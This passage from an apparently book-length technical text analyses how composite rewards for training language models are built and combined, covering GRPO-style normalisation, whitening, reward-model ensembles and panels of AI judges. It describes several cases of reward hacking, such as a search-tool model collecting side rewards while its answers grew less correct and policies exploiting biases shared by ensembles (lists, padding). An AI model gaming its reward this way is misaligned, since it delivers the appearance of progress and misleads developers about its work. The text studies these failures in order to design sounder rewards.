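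The change can still favor the wrong policy on average. A policy that passes one time in ten and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.125 per attempt, less than the 0.20 earned by a policy that never passes but always completes 80 percent of the task. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are possible. The change may be worth making when the alternative is no learning.

They also tested a version that paid the agent Φ after every turn, instead of the change in Φ. An agent that stays at 0.8 for ten turns collects 8 points for the same progress. These agents took longer and more often ran out of space before submitting anything. Their average score was the same, at 0.29, but the average of their best scores in five attempts was 0.35 instead of 0.40. This version also gave earlier actions no credit for later progress, which may explain part of the difference.

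### Side rewards without correct answers

An agent can collect rewards for progress it hasn't made without going around in circles. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts. One was an F1 score, which measured how closely the answer matched the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Another rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved text, and three penalties discouraged excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed commands.

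At training step 500, the model gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8 percent of test questions. By step 1,000 that share had fallen to 19.9 percent, although the training score had risen to about 0.50. The model's answers drew heavily on the text it found, and it used only about one search per question, so it earned the side rewards and avoided the penalties. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on answer length was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

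Using retrieved text is a means to a correct answer, like citing the manual in the boiler rubric, and the model had learned to produce the means without the end. Verma's solution was to make the side terms depend on correctness:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (side terms)

Here σ is a smooth function that rises from 0.5 when F1 is 0 to 0.73 when F1 is 1. If the side terms total 0.5, a completely wrong answer used to earn 0.5 and now earns nothing, while a fully correct one earns about 1.37. Verma reports that this change stopped the model from gaining reward as its answers got worse.

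The formula also switches off the penalties when an answer is wrong, so a model that gets a question wrong loses no reward by searching twenty times first. Verma points out that the formula also depends on the model being partly right fairly often, because otherwise the side terms almost never count.

The side terms seem useful. When Verma rewarded F1 alone, the model searched far too often and training collapsed around step 600. It is less clear which side terms matter. The run without the reward for using retrieved text ran out of memory, Verma paused the run without the penalty for excessive searching, and the run without the penalty for repeated queries had not started when the book came out.

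## A coding reward with overlapping parts

A program has to parse before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass a test. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, train a model to write Python by paying it for each of these stages. A program earns 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing all its tests. If it fails one check, it also fails every later one, so only five totals are possible:

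| Furthest stage the program reaches | Total reward | Gain over the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| Valid syntax | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Compiles | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Runs | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Passes all tests | 0.95 | 0.60 |

A passing program collects all four payments, for a total of 0.95. A program that runs but gives wrong answers earns 0.35.

Whether this reward double counts depends on what the 0.60 stands for. If it is the value that passing adds to a program that already runs, the weights are increments, like the 100, 60 and 140 that the farmer, miller and baker add to the value of the bread. Nothing is then counted twice, and a passing program should earn 0.95.

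But a designer could also mean that a passing program is worth 0.60 in all and that one that merely runs is worth 0.25. Then the sum for a passing program is 0.35 too high, because the 0.60 already includes the value of running, just as the price of bread includes the cost of the flour. The right weights would be the differences between successive stages' values, which are 0.05, 0, 0.20 and 0.35.

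The choice can affect what the model learns. Suppose it can write either a cautious program that always runs but never passes, or an ambitious one that passes with probability p and otherwise crashes. With the original weights, the ambitious program earns more on average when

0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) > 0.35

which requires p to be above about 0.29. With the corrected weights, 0.60p + 0.05(1 − p) has to exceed 0.25, which requires p to be above about 0.36. If the ambitious program works one time in three, the two sets of weights favor opposite choices.

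Hu, Jing and colleagues describe the early rewards as intermediate feedback for programs that don't pass. That fits the increment reading, in which the rewards credit each stage for what it adds, as the rewards for agents' progress did in the previous section. The stage rewards therefore probably don't double count.

### Payments for similarity, speed and clean runs

The same reward has three more terms. One adds 0.05 for answering in the required format. Another adds up to 0.20 for speed, but only for programs that pass all their tests, so this term is one more increment. A program that takes half as long as the reference solution gets 0.10 for speed.

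The third term gives up to 0.30 for having the same structure as the reference solution, ignoring variable names, and is harder to justify. If similarity matters only because the reference is correct, the reward counts a means on top of its end, like the points for citing the boiler manual. The term can also work against the speed term, since a faster method often has a different structure. For example, leaving out the format points, a passing program that runs twice as fast as the reference and has a similarity score of 0.5 scores 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.20. A copy of the reference that runs at the reference's speed scores 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25.

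*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding reward with a different overlap. One component is the share of tests that a program passes. Another is 1 if the program runs without errors and 0 otherwise. A program fails any test on which it crashes, so the pass rate already penalizes many of the same errors. In a plain sum of these two components, a program that runs cleanly but fails every test scores 1, while one that passes 60 percent of its tests and crashes on the others scores 0.6.

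The paper compares models trained with and without the bug component, so its results show what the overlap did. With the paper's own training method, adding the component reduced the share of faulty programs on one benchmark, CodeContests, from 13.2 to 2.5 percent. The average pass rate fell on all four benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. With the older comparison method, the component also reduced errors, but the pass rate rose on three of the four benchmarks. The extra weight on clean runs clearly reduced errors, but its effect on correctness is uncertain. A developer who thinks a crash is worse than a wrong answer might want that extra weight.

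### GRPO and GDPO

The older method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It is the variant from the start of the report that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) ÷ std(R)

Suppose the model writes four programs for one problem. One passes all its tests, two run but fail, and one compiles but crashes. The stage rewards alone give them 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.10. The mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the advantages are 1.42, −0.24, −0.24 and −0.93.

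GRPO adds up the components before it normalizes, so a component whose scores vary widely has more influence on the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this bias as a way for models to exploit a composite reward, and reweights the components by their variances.

Liu and colleagues object that normalizing the total loses information. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail components. If the first answer passes neither and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same.

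Their method, GDPO, normalizes each component k within the group before adding:

Aₖ,ᵢ = (rₖ,ᵢ − mean(rₖ)) ÷ std(rₖ)

It then takes the weighted sum of these scores and rescales the result across the whole batch of prompts. Before rescaling, the second answer in the example gets 0.71 for passing one component and 1.41 for passing both.

A small model trained to call software tools averaged 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7 percent with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. A model trained to solve math problems within a length limit scored 29.4 percent with GDPO and 23.1 percent with GRPO on AIME, a set of competition problems. The model had scored 29.8 percent before this training, so GDPO shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

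These are useful gains, but GDPO doesn't remove overlaps. If a developer enters a component twice, GDPO normalizes and adds both copies. It can also distort weights that were already right, because it in effect divides each component's weight by that component's standard deviation in the group, as Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*.

In the stage rewards, passing is worth 0.60 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4 times as much as running. If seven of eight programs run and four pass, dividing by the standard deviations (0.35 for running and 0.53 for passing) reduces the ratio to about 1.6. If four run and one passes, the ratio is about 3.6. The ratio would therefore change from problem to problem, even if the designer had carefully worked out what each stage adds.

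### The variance of a sum

GRPO's denominator does respond to overlap, because the spread of a total depends on whether its parts move together. For two components,

Var(r₁ + r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) + 2 Cov(r₁, r₂)

The covariance, Cov(r₁, r₂), is the average product of the two scores' deviations from their means. It equals σ₁σ₂ρ, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41 when they are uncorrelated and 2 when they are identical. With more components, the variance of the total is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs, including each component paired with itself, which gives its variance.

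If a reward has only one component and a developer enters it twice, GRPO's numerator and denominator both double, so the advantages stay the same. When the sum also contains another component, GRPO's normalization doesn't correct the double counting. It divides both components by the same number, so the duplicated one still has twice the weight it should have relative to the other.

The method in *CorrGRPO* keeps GRPO's numerator and replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations:

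Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) ÷ √(Σₖ Σₘ ρₖₘ)

The purpose is to stop components measured on a large scale from dominating the denominator. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three components are almost perfectly correlated, but the third component's variance alone is 91 percent of the total variance.

Of the four programs in the group, three run and one passes, so the correlation between running and passing is 1/3. All four have valid syntax and compile, so those two components don't vary and drop out of the calculation. The denominator is √(1 + 1 + 2/3) = 1.63, and the advantages are 0.31, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.21. These are in the same proportions as GRPO's advantages but about 4.5 times smaller.

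This is true in general. Hu, Jing and colleagues prove that, within a group, their method multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same positive number. The method can therefore change how much one problem counts relative to another, but not how much one component of the reward counts relative to the others. They write that "duplicating the same reward does not double the advantage", which is correct when that reward is the only component, and is then also true of GRPO.

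The reported gains are still substantial. After training with the method, the largest model solved 55 of 228 coding problems it had not trained on, compared with 36 after training with GRPO and 37 with GDPO. Its average over four coding benchmarks was 51.5 percent, compared with 47.3 percent for GRPO. The method also beat GRPO on average in tool calling, and in most tests of whether agents could finish a task while resisting malicious instructions.

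These gains probably do not come from handling overlap better. Training also penalizes the model for drifting away from its starting point, and this penalty has more influence when the advantages shrink because it stays the same size. This may partly explain why the models kept more variety in their answers, which Hu, Jing and colleagues think helped. The benefit was also much smaller or absent when they combined the method with other variants of GRPO. The average rose from 50.3 to 51.6 percent with CISPO and from 50.7 to 50.9 percent with DAPO, but fell from 48.9 to 48.2 percent with GDPO. A useful control would be to train with GRPO after shrinking all its advantages by a similar factor.

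### Whitening

Two other methods do change the relative weights. Both use whitening, which turns correlated scores into uncorrelated ones of equal spread. Some systems apply whitening to the criteria in a rubric.

Let A₁ and A₂ be two components with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Their sum has a variance of 2(1 + ρ) and their difference has a variance of 2(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9 these are 3.8 and 0.2, because the components nearly always move together and seldom differ. Whitening divides the sum by √(1 + ρ) and the difference by √(1 − ρ), so that both have a variance of 2, and then builds two new scores from them:

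z₁ = ½[(A₁ + A₂)/√(1 + ρ) + (A₁ − A₂)/√(1 − ρ)]

z₂ = ½[(A₁ + A₂)/√(1 + ρ) − (A₁ − A₂)/√(1 − ρ)]

Whitening shrinks the variation that the components share and amplifies the differences between them. For any number of components, it multiplies the list of scores by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the table of their correlations. Other transformations also produce uncorrelated scores, but this one keeps each new score as close as possible to its original.

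*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes using whitening to train Meituan's language model LongCat-Flash. The method, RDPO, first places each answer's score on a bell curve, using its rank and its distance from neighboring scores, so that one outlier can't dominate a group. It then whitens the components before adding them up, because summing overlapping rewards can "double-count the same variation".

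In a trial on a smaller model, GDPO scored 78.6 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Adding whitening alone raised the score to 81.3, adding the bell-curve step alone raised it to 81.7, and adding both raised it to 83.6. But on one creative writing test, the combination scored 21.5, compared with 24.0 for GDPO and 30.1 before training. The reported results for LongCat-Flash itself compare RDPO with GRPO. They show large gains in writing and mixed results in coding, but they can't show how much whitening contributed.

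Some of the correlation that RDPO removes is deliberate. On math and coding problems, a component rewards short answers, and Bai and colleagues cap it when the answer is wrong so that the model can't earn points just by being brief. Liu and colleagues found that a condition like this works better than lowering the weight of a length component. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, because keeping answers short was so much easier than getting them right. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent.

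A condition like this makes brevity and correctness rise and fall together. Rewarding brevity still doesn't count correctness twice, because a short correct answer is better than a long correct one. Whitening treats the correlation as redundancy anyway.

### When whitening reverses a reward

Olaleye and colleagues study whitening with unequal weights, in a method called WAS-PO. If a developer gives the whitened scores z₁ and z₂ the weights a and b, the weights on the original components are

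v₁ = (a + b)/(2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b)/(2√(1 − ρ))

v₂ = (a + b)/(2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b)/(2√(1 − ρ))

Suppose a is larger than b. As the correlation approaches 1, the second term grows without limit, and v₂ becomes negative. This happens when (a − b)²(1 + ρ) is greater than (a + b)²(1 − ρ), which simplifies to

ρ > 2ab/(a² + b²)

Beyond this threshold, training pushes down a component that the developer wanted to raise. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the original components are 2.94 and −2.01.

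They saw this happen when they trained a model on school math problems. A correct answer had a weight of 1. Stating the answer in the requested form had a weight of 0.3 and counted only if the answer was correct. At first the model nearly always used the requested form, so the two components had a correlation of about 0.98. The table shows the average of each component during training:

| Training step | Correct, GDPO | Format, GDPO | Correct, WAS-PO | Format, WAS-PO |
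|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

Under WAS-PO, answers that were correct but ignored the requested format received the highest advantages. Such answers were easy to write, because the grading program accepted the last number in the text if it found no formatted answer. As the model dropped the format, the correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50. But WAS-PO uses a running average of past correlations, which was still too high, so the reversal continued.

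The harm came from how the method combined the two components. Both were reasonable, and the model didn't exploit a flaw in either. Olaleye and colleagues point out that the component with the smaller weight could just as well be a safety reward, and they advise against whitening a safety reward unless something keeps its weight from becoming negative.

In tool calling, where nothing collapsed, the results depend on which score one looks at. The training score below is the average weighted reward during training, and accuracy is on held-out problems:

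| Number of components | Training score, GDPO | Training score, WAS-PO | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Accuracy, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three or four components, WAS-PO had a higher training score than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but it was never more accurate on held-out problems. The differences in accuracy with two and three components could be due to chance, and the figures for four come from only two runs. WAS-PO also normalizes scores over the whole batch instead of within each group, and nobody has tested that change separately with three or four components. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend the method for improving held-out accuracy.

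### One reward entered twice

Suppose a developer wants two unrelated outcomes, A and B, to count equally, but enters A twice by mistake. The reward then has three components, each with a weight of 1 and the same spread. A method that corrects for double counting should make A's total weight equal to B's.

GRPO, GDPO and CorrGRPO all end up with a multiple of 2A + B, so A counts twice as much as B. Whitening corrects only part of this error, even in this simple case. It gives each copy of A a weight of 1/√2 = 0.71 and leaves B at 1, so A still counts 1.41 times as much as B. With k copies, A would count √k times as much.

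A stronger correction multiplies the weights by Σ^(−1) instead of Σ^(−1/2). These are called regression weights, because linear regression uses the same formula. Two components with a weight of 1 and a correlation of ρ each get 1/(1 + ρ). As the correlation approaches 1, each copy of A gets 0.5, and A and B count equally. (With exact copies, Σ has no inverse, so one has to take the limit.)

But regression weights pass this test only because the copies have equal weights. If the weights are a and b, with a larger, the lighter component gets a weight proportional to b − ρa, which is negative whenever the correlation ρ exceeds b/a. For weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens above a correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for whitening.

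### Two outcomes that rise together

Now suppose the developer wants boiler instructions to be both correct and clear, each for its own sake, and values each at 1. The two scores have a correlation of 0.9. A third component, B, is unrelated to them and also has a weight of 1. These weights need no correction, but whitening cuts those on correctness and clarity to 1/√1.9 = 0.73 each, and regression weights cut them to 0.53.

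| | Total weight of A, entered twice | Weight of each of two wanted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer intends | 1 | 1 |
| Plain sum, GDPO or CorrGRPO | 2 | 1 |
| Whitening | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| Regression weights | 1 | 0.53 |

*Weights are relative to B, and all components have the same spread.*

The cut can change which answer scores higher. The developer prefers an answer that is 1 standard deviation better than another on correctness, 0.8 worse on B, and equally clear. After whitening, its lead on correctness counts for only 0.73, and the other answer scores higher.

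No other formula that uses only the correlations and the developer's weights can fix this. Suppose again that two components have a correlation of 0.9 and a weight of 1 each. If they are correctness and clarity, both should keep a weight of 1. If they are two judges' ratings of correctness, each should get 0.5 so that correctness counts once. If one is correctness and the other is citing the manual, which matters only as a means to correctness, the weights should be 1 and 0. The inputs are the same in all three cases, so the formula has to return the same weights.

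Bai and colleagues' diagnostic has the same limitation. For two components it equals 1/(1 + |ρ|), which they interpret as the share of independent information in the sum. It is 0.50 when one component exactly duplicates the other, and 0.53 when the components are two separately valuable outcomes with a correlation of 0.9.

The coding reward shows how little correlation reveals about dependence. A program can't pass its tests without running, and that never changes. Hu, Jing and colleagues show that the correlation between running and passing nevertheless depends on how often each happens:

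ρ = √[p_pass(1 − p_run) ÷ (p_run(1 − p_pass))]

They trained a model on these two components alone. After the share of its programs that ran had reached about 94 percent, the share that passed rose from about 36 to 54 percent. For those averages, the formula gives a correlation that rises from 0.19 to 0.27. The correlation would be 1 if some programs crashed and every program that ran also passed. A developer who used the correlation to decide how much to discount the reward for running would keep changing the discount, even though the relation between running and passing stayed the same.

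### What correlation does during training

Correlation still affects what a model learns. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive how much one small training step changes each component. Let s be an answer's total score and η the size of the step. In their idealized version, the step multiplies the probability of each answer by about 1 + η(s − mean(s)). The average of component r then changes by about

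η × Cov(r, s)

A component rises if answers with high totals also tend to score well on it, and falls if they tend to score badly on it, even if its weight is positive. In the boiler example, correctness has a covariance of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 with the plain sum and B has a covariance of 1, so correctness improves almost twice as fast as B at first.

Correctness improves faster because clarity is also in the reward, but this is not double counting. A change that makes answers both more correct and clearer is worth 2 to the developer, and a change that improves only B is worth 1, so training should favor the first.

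Negative covariance can be a problem. Lu and Jiang trained models on math problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. On one small model, most of the nine established methods they tried improved brevity and clarity while accuracy fell from its peak. On another model of similar size, with the same procedure, most methods improved all three. Their own method raises a component's weight when its covariance with the training signal gets too low. On one set of math problems, it raised final accuracy to 0.435, from 0.358 with a plain weighted sum. The method uses covariance to detect when a wanted outcome is declining, which doesn't require deciding whether two components are the same.

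### Three meanings of a weight

Olaleye and colleagues make clear that the right way to combine components depends on what the weights mean, and they give three readings.

A weight can represent how much one point on a component is worth, as the 3 points and 2 points in the boiler rubric do. In that case, the developer should add up the raw scores, as GRPO does, and doesn't need to correct for correlation between components. The developer still has to remove duplicate components by hand.

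Olaleye and colleagues interpret a weight as applying to the part of a component that whitening separates from the others. They don't want a weight of 0.3 on length to grow just because length correlates with accuracy. But it is hard to say what a developer wants from the separated part. In the math example, that part of the format score mostly distinguished formatted correct answers from unformatted ones, and WAS-PO still penalized the format.

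A weight can instead represent how closely the total should move with each component. Regression weights achieve this, and by Lu and Jiang's result they also make each component improve at first in proportion to its weight. Someone who wanted correctness, clarity and B to improve at equal rates could use them. That is a goal for the pace of training, though, and gives little guidance on which of two answers is better.

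People who build composite indicators have run into the same confusion. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) measured a variable's importance by a statistic based on how much of an index's variation is associated with that variable. The official weights hardly ever matched this measure, because the variables are correlated and differ in spread. A reader who takes a weight of 20 percent to mean 20 percent of the influence will usually be wrong, even when the weight correctly states what the index's designers think a point on that variable is worth.

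Olaleye and colleagues advise developers to merge components that measure nearly the same thing, or at least not to whiten them. A high correlation is a good way to find candidates for merging. To decide whether to merge a pair, the developer can use the drug company's test, comparing two answers that differ on only one component. For running and passing, these would be two programs that fail their tests, only one of which runs. If the developer prefers the one that runs, it deserves some extra reward, however closely the two scores are correlated.

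## Several reward models scoring the same answer

Developers also put near-duplicates into a reward on purpose. A reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, so it overrates some answers, and training steers the policy toward them. One defense is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates will usually score lower on the others.

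### Averaging and adding

Averaging the scores of five models of correctness works like splitting the weight between the two judges who rated the boiler instructions. The developer uses five pieces of evidence about correctness but counts correctness only once in the reward.

When several reward models score the same quality and each is added to the total separately, that quality is counted more than once. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard weighted sum of several reward models, in which the weights add up to 1. If five models scored correctness and one scored clarity, all with equal weights, correctness would get five-sixths of the total weight.

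Averaging gets the weights right but has a less visible risk. A developer who sees five high ratings may treat them as five independent confirmations, trust the total too much, and train against it for too long.

### What five models are worth

Suppose each of n models rates an answer with an error of variance σ², and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error comes from n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

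Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

If the errors were independent, the average of m models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) finds that the accuracy of combined models levels off for the same reason.

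The effective number matters because optimization selects high scores, and some scores are high only because of errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies a program that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the program overrates the answer it keeps by at most σ√(2 ln K ÷ m) on average, where σ is the standard deviation of one model's errors and m is the effective number. With 32 answers, this limit is 2.6σ for one model, 1.2σ for five independent models, and 2.4σ for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

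Here ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, not between their scores. Good models give similar scores because they respond to the same quality. Suppose true correctness has a variance of 4 across answers and each model adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Any two models' scores then have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8, but their errors are uncorrelated, so five models count as five independent measurements.

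Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify the shared errors from the scores alone. If all five models add a point for a bulleted list, their scores are the same as if the list made the answer a point better. The developer needs an outside check, such as human ratings or a program that verifies answers.

A stronger AI judge is an imperfect substitute, because its own error enters every comparison. Suppose the five models and the judge all have independent errors with a variance of 1. Measured against the judge, each model's error has a variance of 2, and any two models' errors have a covariance of 1. The errors therefore appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the five models appear to be worth only about 1.7 independent models.

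### Two experiments from 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment, so they knew the right scores. They trained sets of five much smaller reward models on its labels. In one version they made 25 percent of the labels wrong, because human raters disagree at least that often. They then optimized against the small models and checked whether the large model's score rose too.

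They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. When a program chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final result by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The large model's score never began to fall with the minimum or the penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

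In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalty reduced this problem, but removing it also required a second, small penalty for drifting away from the original model. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the results worse.

These are impressive results for models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the training data and the starting values of the output layer. But the experiment treated the large model's scores as correct. If the large model overrated long answers and the small models learned this from it, the experiment would count long answers as better.

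Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences instead. They also varied pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text, by training five models from scratch with different seeds. They then trained each model five times on the preferences, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

On familiar data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. They differed more on answers that one of them had selected. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave the chosen summaries an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models with the same pretraining gave the chosen summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Models that share pretraining start from the same internal features, so they tend to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar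 text.

Summaries chosen by an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining beat the original model's summaries 90.0 percent of the time. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the comparisons, so all these figures may be too high.

Combining reward models with different pretraining did not prevent every failure. After training against an ensemble, a chat model wrote about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. A summarization model doubled the length of its summaries. Another model, trained to be factual, wrote short summaries with few numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so combining the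 scores couldn't prevent them.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since proved both halves of this result. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the gap between the results of training on the mean of n models and training on the true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, training approaches the result of using the biased reward, and adding more models doesn't remove the bias.

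### Mean, minimum or penalty

The three rules can rank the same answers differently. In this example, five models score three answers, and the penalty is half the variance:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model gives a very low score | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | 1.2 | −2 | −0.08 |
| All models give a moderate score | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Padded, and all models overrate it | 1.5 each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

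The mean ranks the first answer above the second, and the other two rules reverse the order. The reversal is correct if the low score reflects a real fault that the other four models missed, but not if the model that gave it is mistaken. The padded answer ranks first under all three rules.

A penalty for disagreement can therefore give false reassurance. Afrin and Shihab show how expected disagreement falls as errors become more alike. For five models with an error variance of 1, their formulas give:

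| Correlation of errors | Effective number of models | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The last two columns always add up to 1, so the penalty is smallest when the average is least reliable. This is a particular concern when the models share most of their parts. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measures uncertainty by the variance among the scores of ten reward models that share one network and differ only in their final layers. An error in the shared network is likely to affect all ten scores similarly.

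Taking the minimum is also a problem because the models' scores may not share a zero point. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all its scores for that prompt would fit the data equally well. Such a shift doesn't change which answer has the highest mean, but it can determine which model supplies the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each model to keep its scores near zero.

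AI judges that mark on a fixed scale can differ in the same way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 of them on school essays marked out of 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, although all 12 correlated similarly with human marks. The lowest score from such a panel would usually be the harshest judge's.

The choice of rule seems to matter less than the choice of models. In the summary experiment, with different pretraining, the win rate for the largest models was 90.0 percent with the mean and 88.3 percent with the minimum. For the smallest models, it was 72.1 percent with the mean and 72.7 percent with the minimum. Afrin and Shihab had five models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the penalized mean for 13 each, and the best single model for 9. Only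 3 percent of the answers were correct because the model that wrote them was weak, so this can't settle which rule is best. The mean is a reasonable default, and the other two are useful mainly when one model is likely to fail where the others don't.

### Panels of AI judges

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve the problem of shared pretraining. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models.

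All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong on the same pair. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

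*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, with an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those correlations, a panel drawn from a single family could be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent judges, however large it was. The limit rises to 2.9 if every judge comes from a different family. This panel still beat every one of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number is small.

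Scoring an answer again with the same judge adds even less. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls were enough to make a judge's essay scores stable, and that averaging more calls didn't bring them closer to human marks.

### Length as a common factor

Averaging the models' scores keeps what they have in common and shrinks the rest. This helps in the cases discussed so far, where the common part is quality. When the models score different criteria, the common part may be something nobody wanted to reward.

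Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model, ArmoRM, that gives each answer 19 scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Most of the scores had a high correlation with verbosity. Suppose each of the other 18 has a correlation of 0.5 with length and they are otherwise unrelated. Length then accounts for 25 percent of each score's variance. In their average, the length part keeps its full size while the other parts largely cancel, so length accounts for

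0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75/18) = 86 percent

The developer gave length no weight of its own, and the weights on the 18 scores add up to 1, but length still dominates the total. This is double counting, because each of the 18 scores depends a little on length.

ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt but are never negative, so no choice of weights could cancel a bias toward length that all the scores share. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust each score r first:

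r′ = r − λ × (verbosity score)

λ is chosen separately for each score so that r′ is uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference set of answers. This removes only the correlation with verbosity, whereas whitening would shrink everything the scores have in common.

The adjusted model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the original model. The two models also differed in several other ways, so the result doesn't show how much the length adjustment helped. The adjustment can also remove reward for useful length. For example, boiler instructions are longer when they include a necessary safety step. Because λ comes from a fixed set of answers, the link between reward and length can return once training changes how the policy writes.

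*From Many Voices to One* applies a similar idea to panels of judges. It uses a statistical model to estimate quality separately from influences, such as answer length, that affect several judges at once. In the math comparison above, a version of this method found a correct answer to 11 problems, one fewer than the plain mean.

### One judge scoring several criteria

A single judge can also produce several scores that mostly reflect one overall impression. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four language models judge answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The scores for most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had found a milder version in GPT-4o's judgments, where one underlying factor strongly influenced the scores for correctness, completeness and style but hardly influenced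 those for safety or conciseness.

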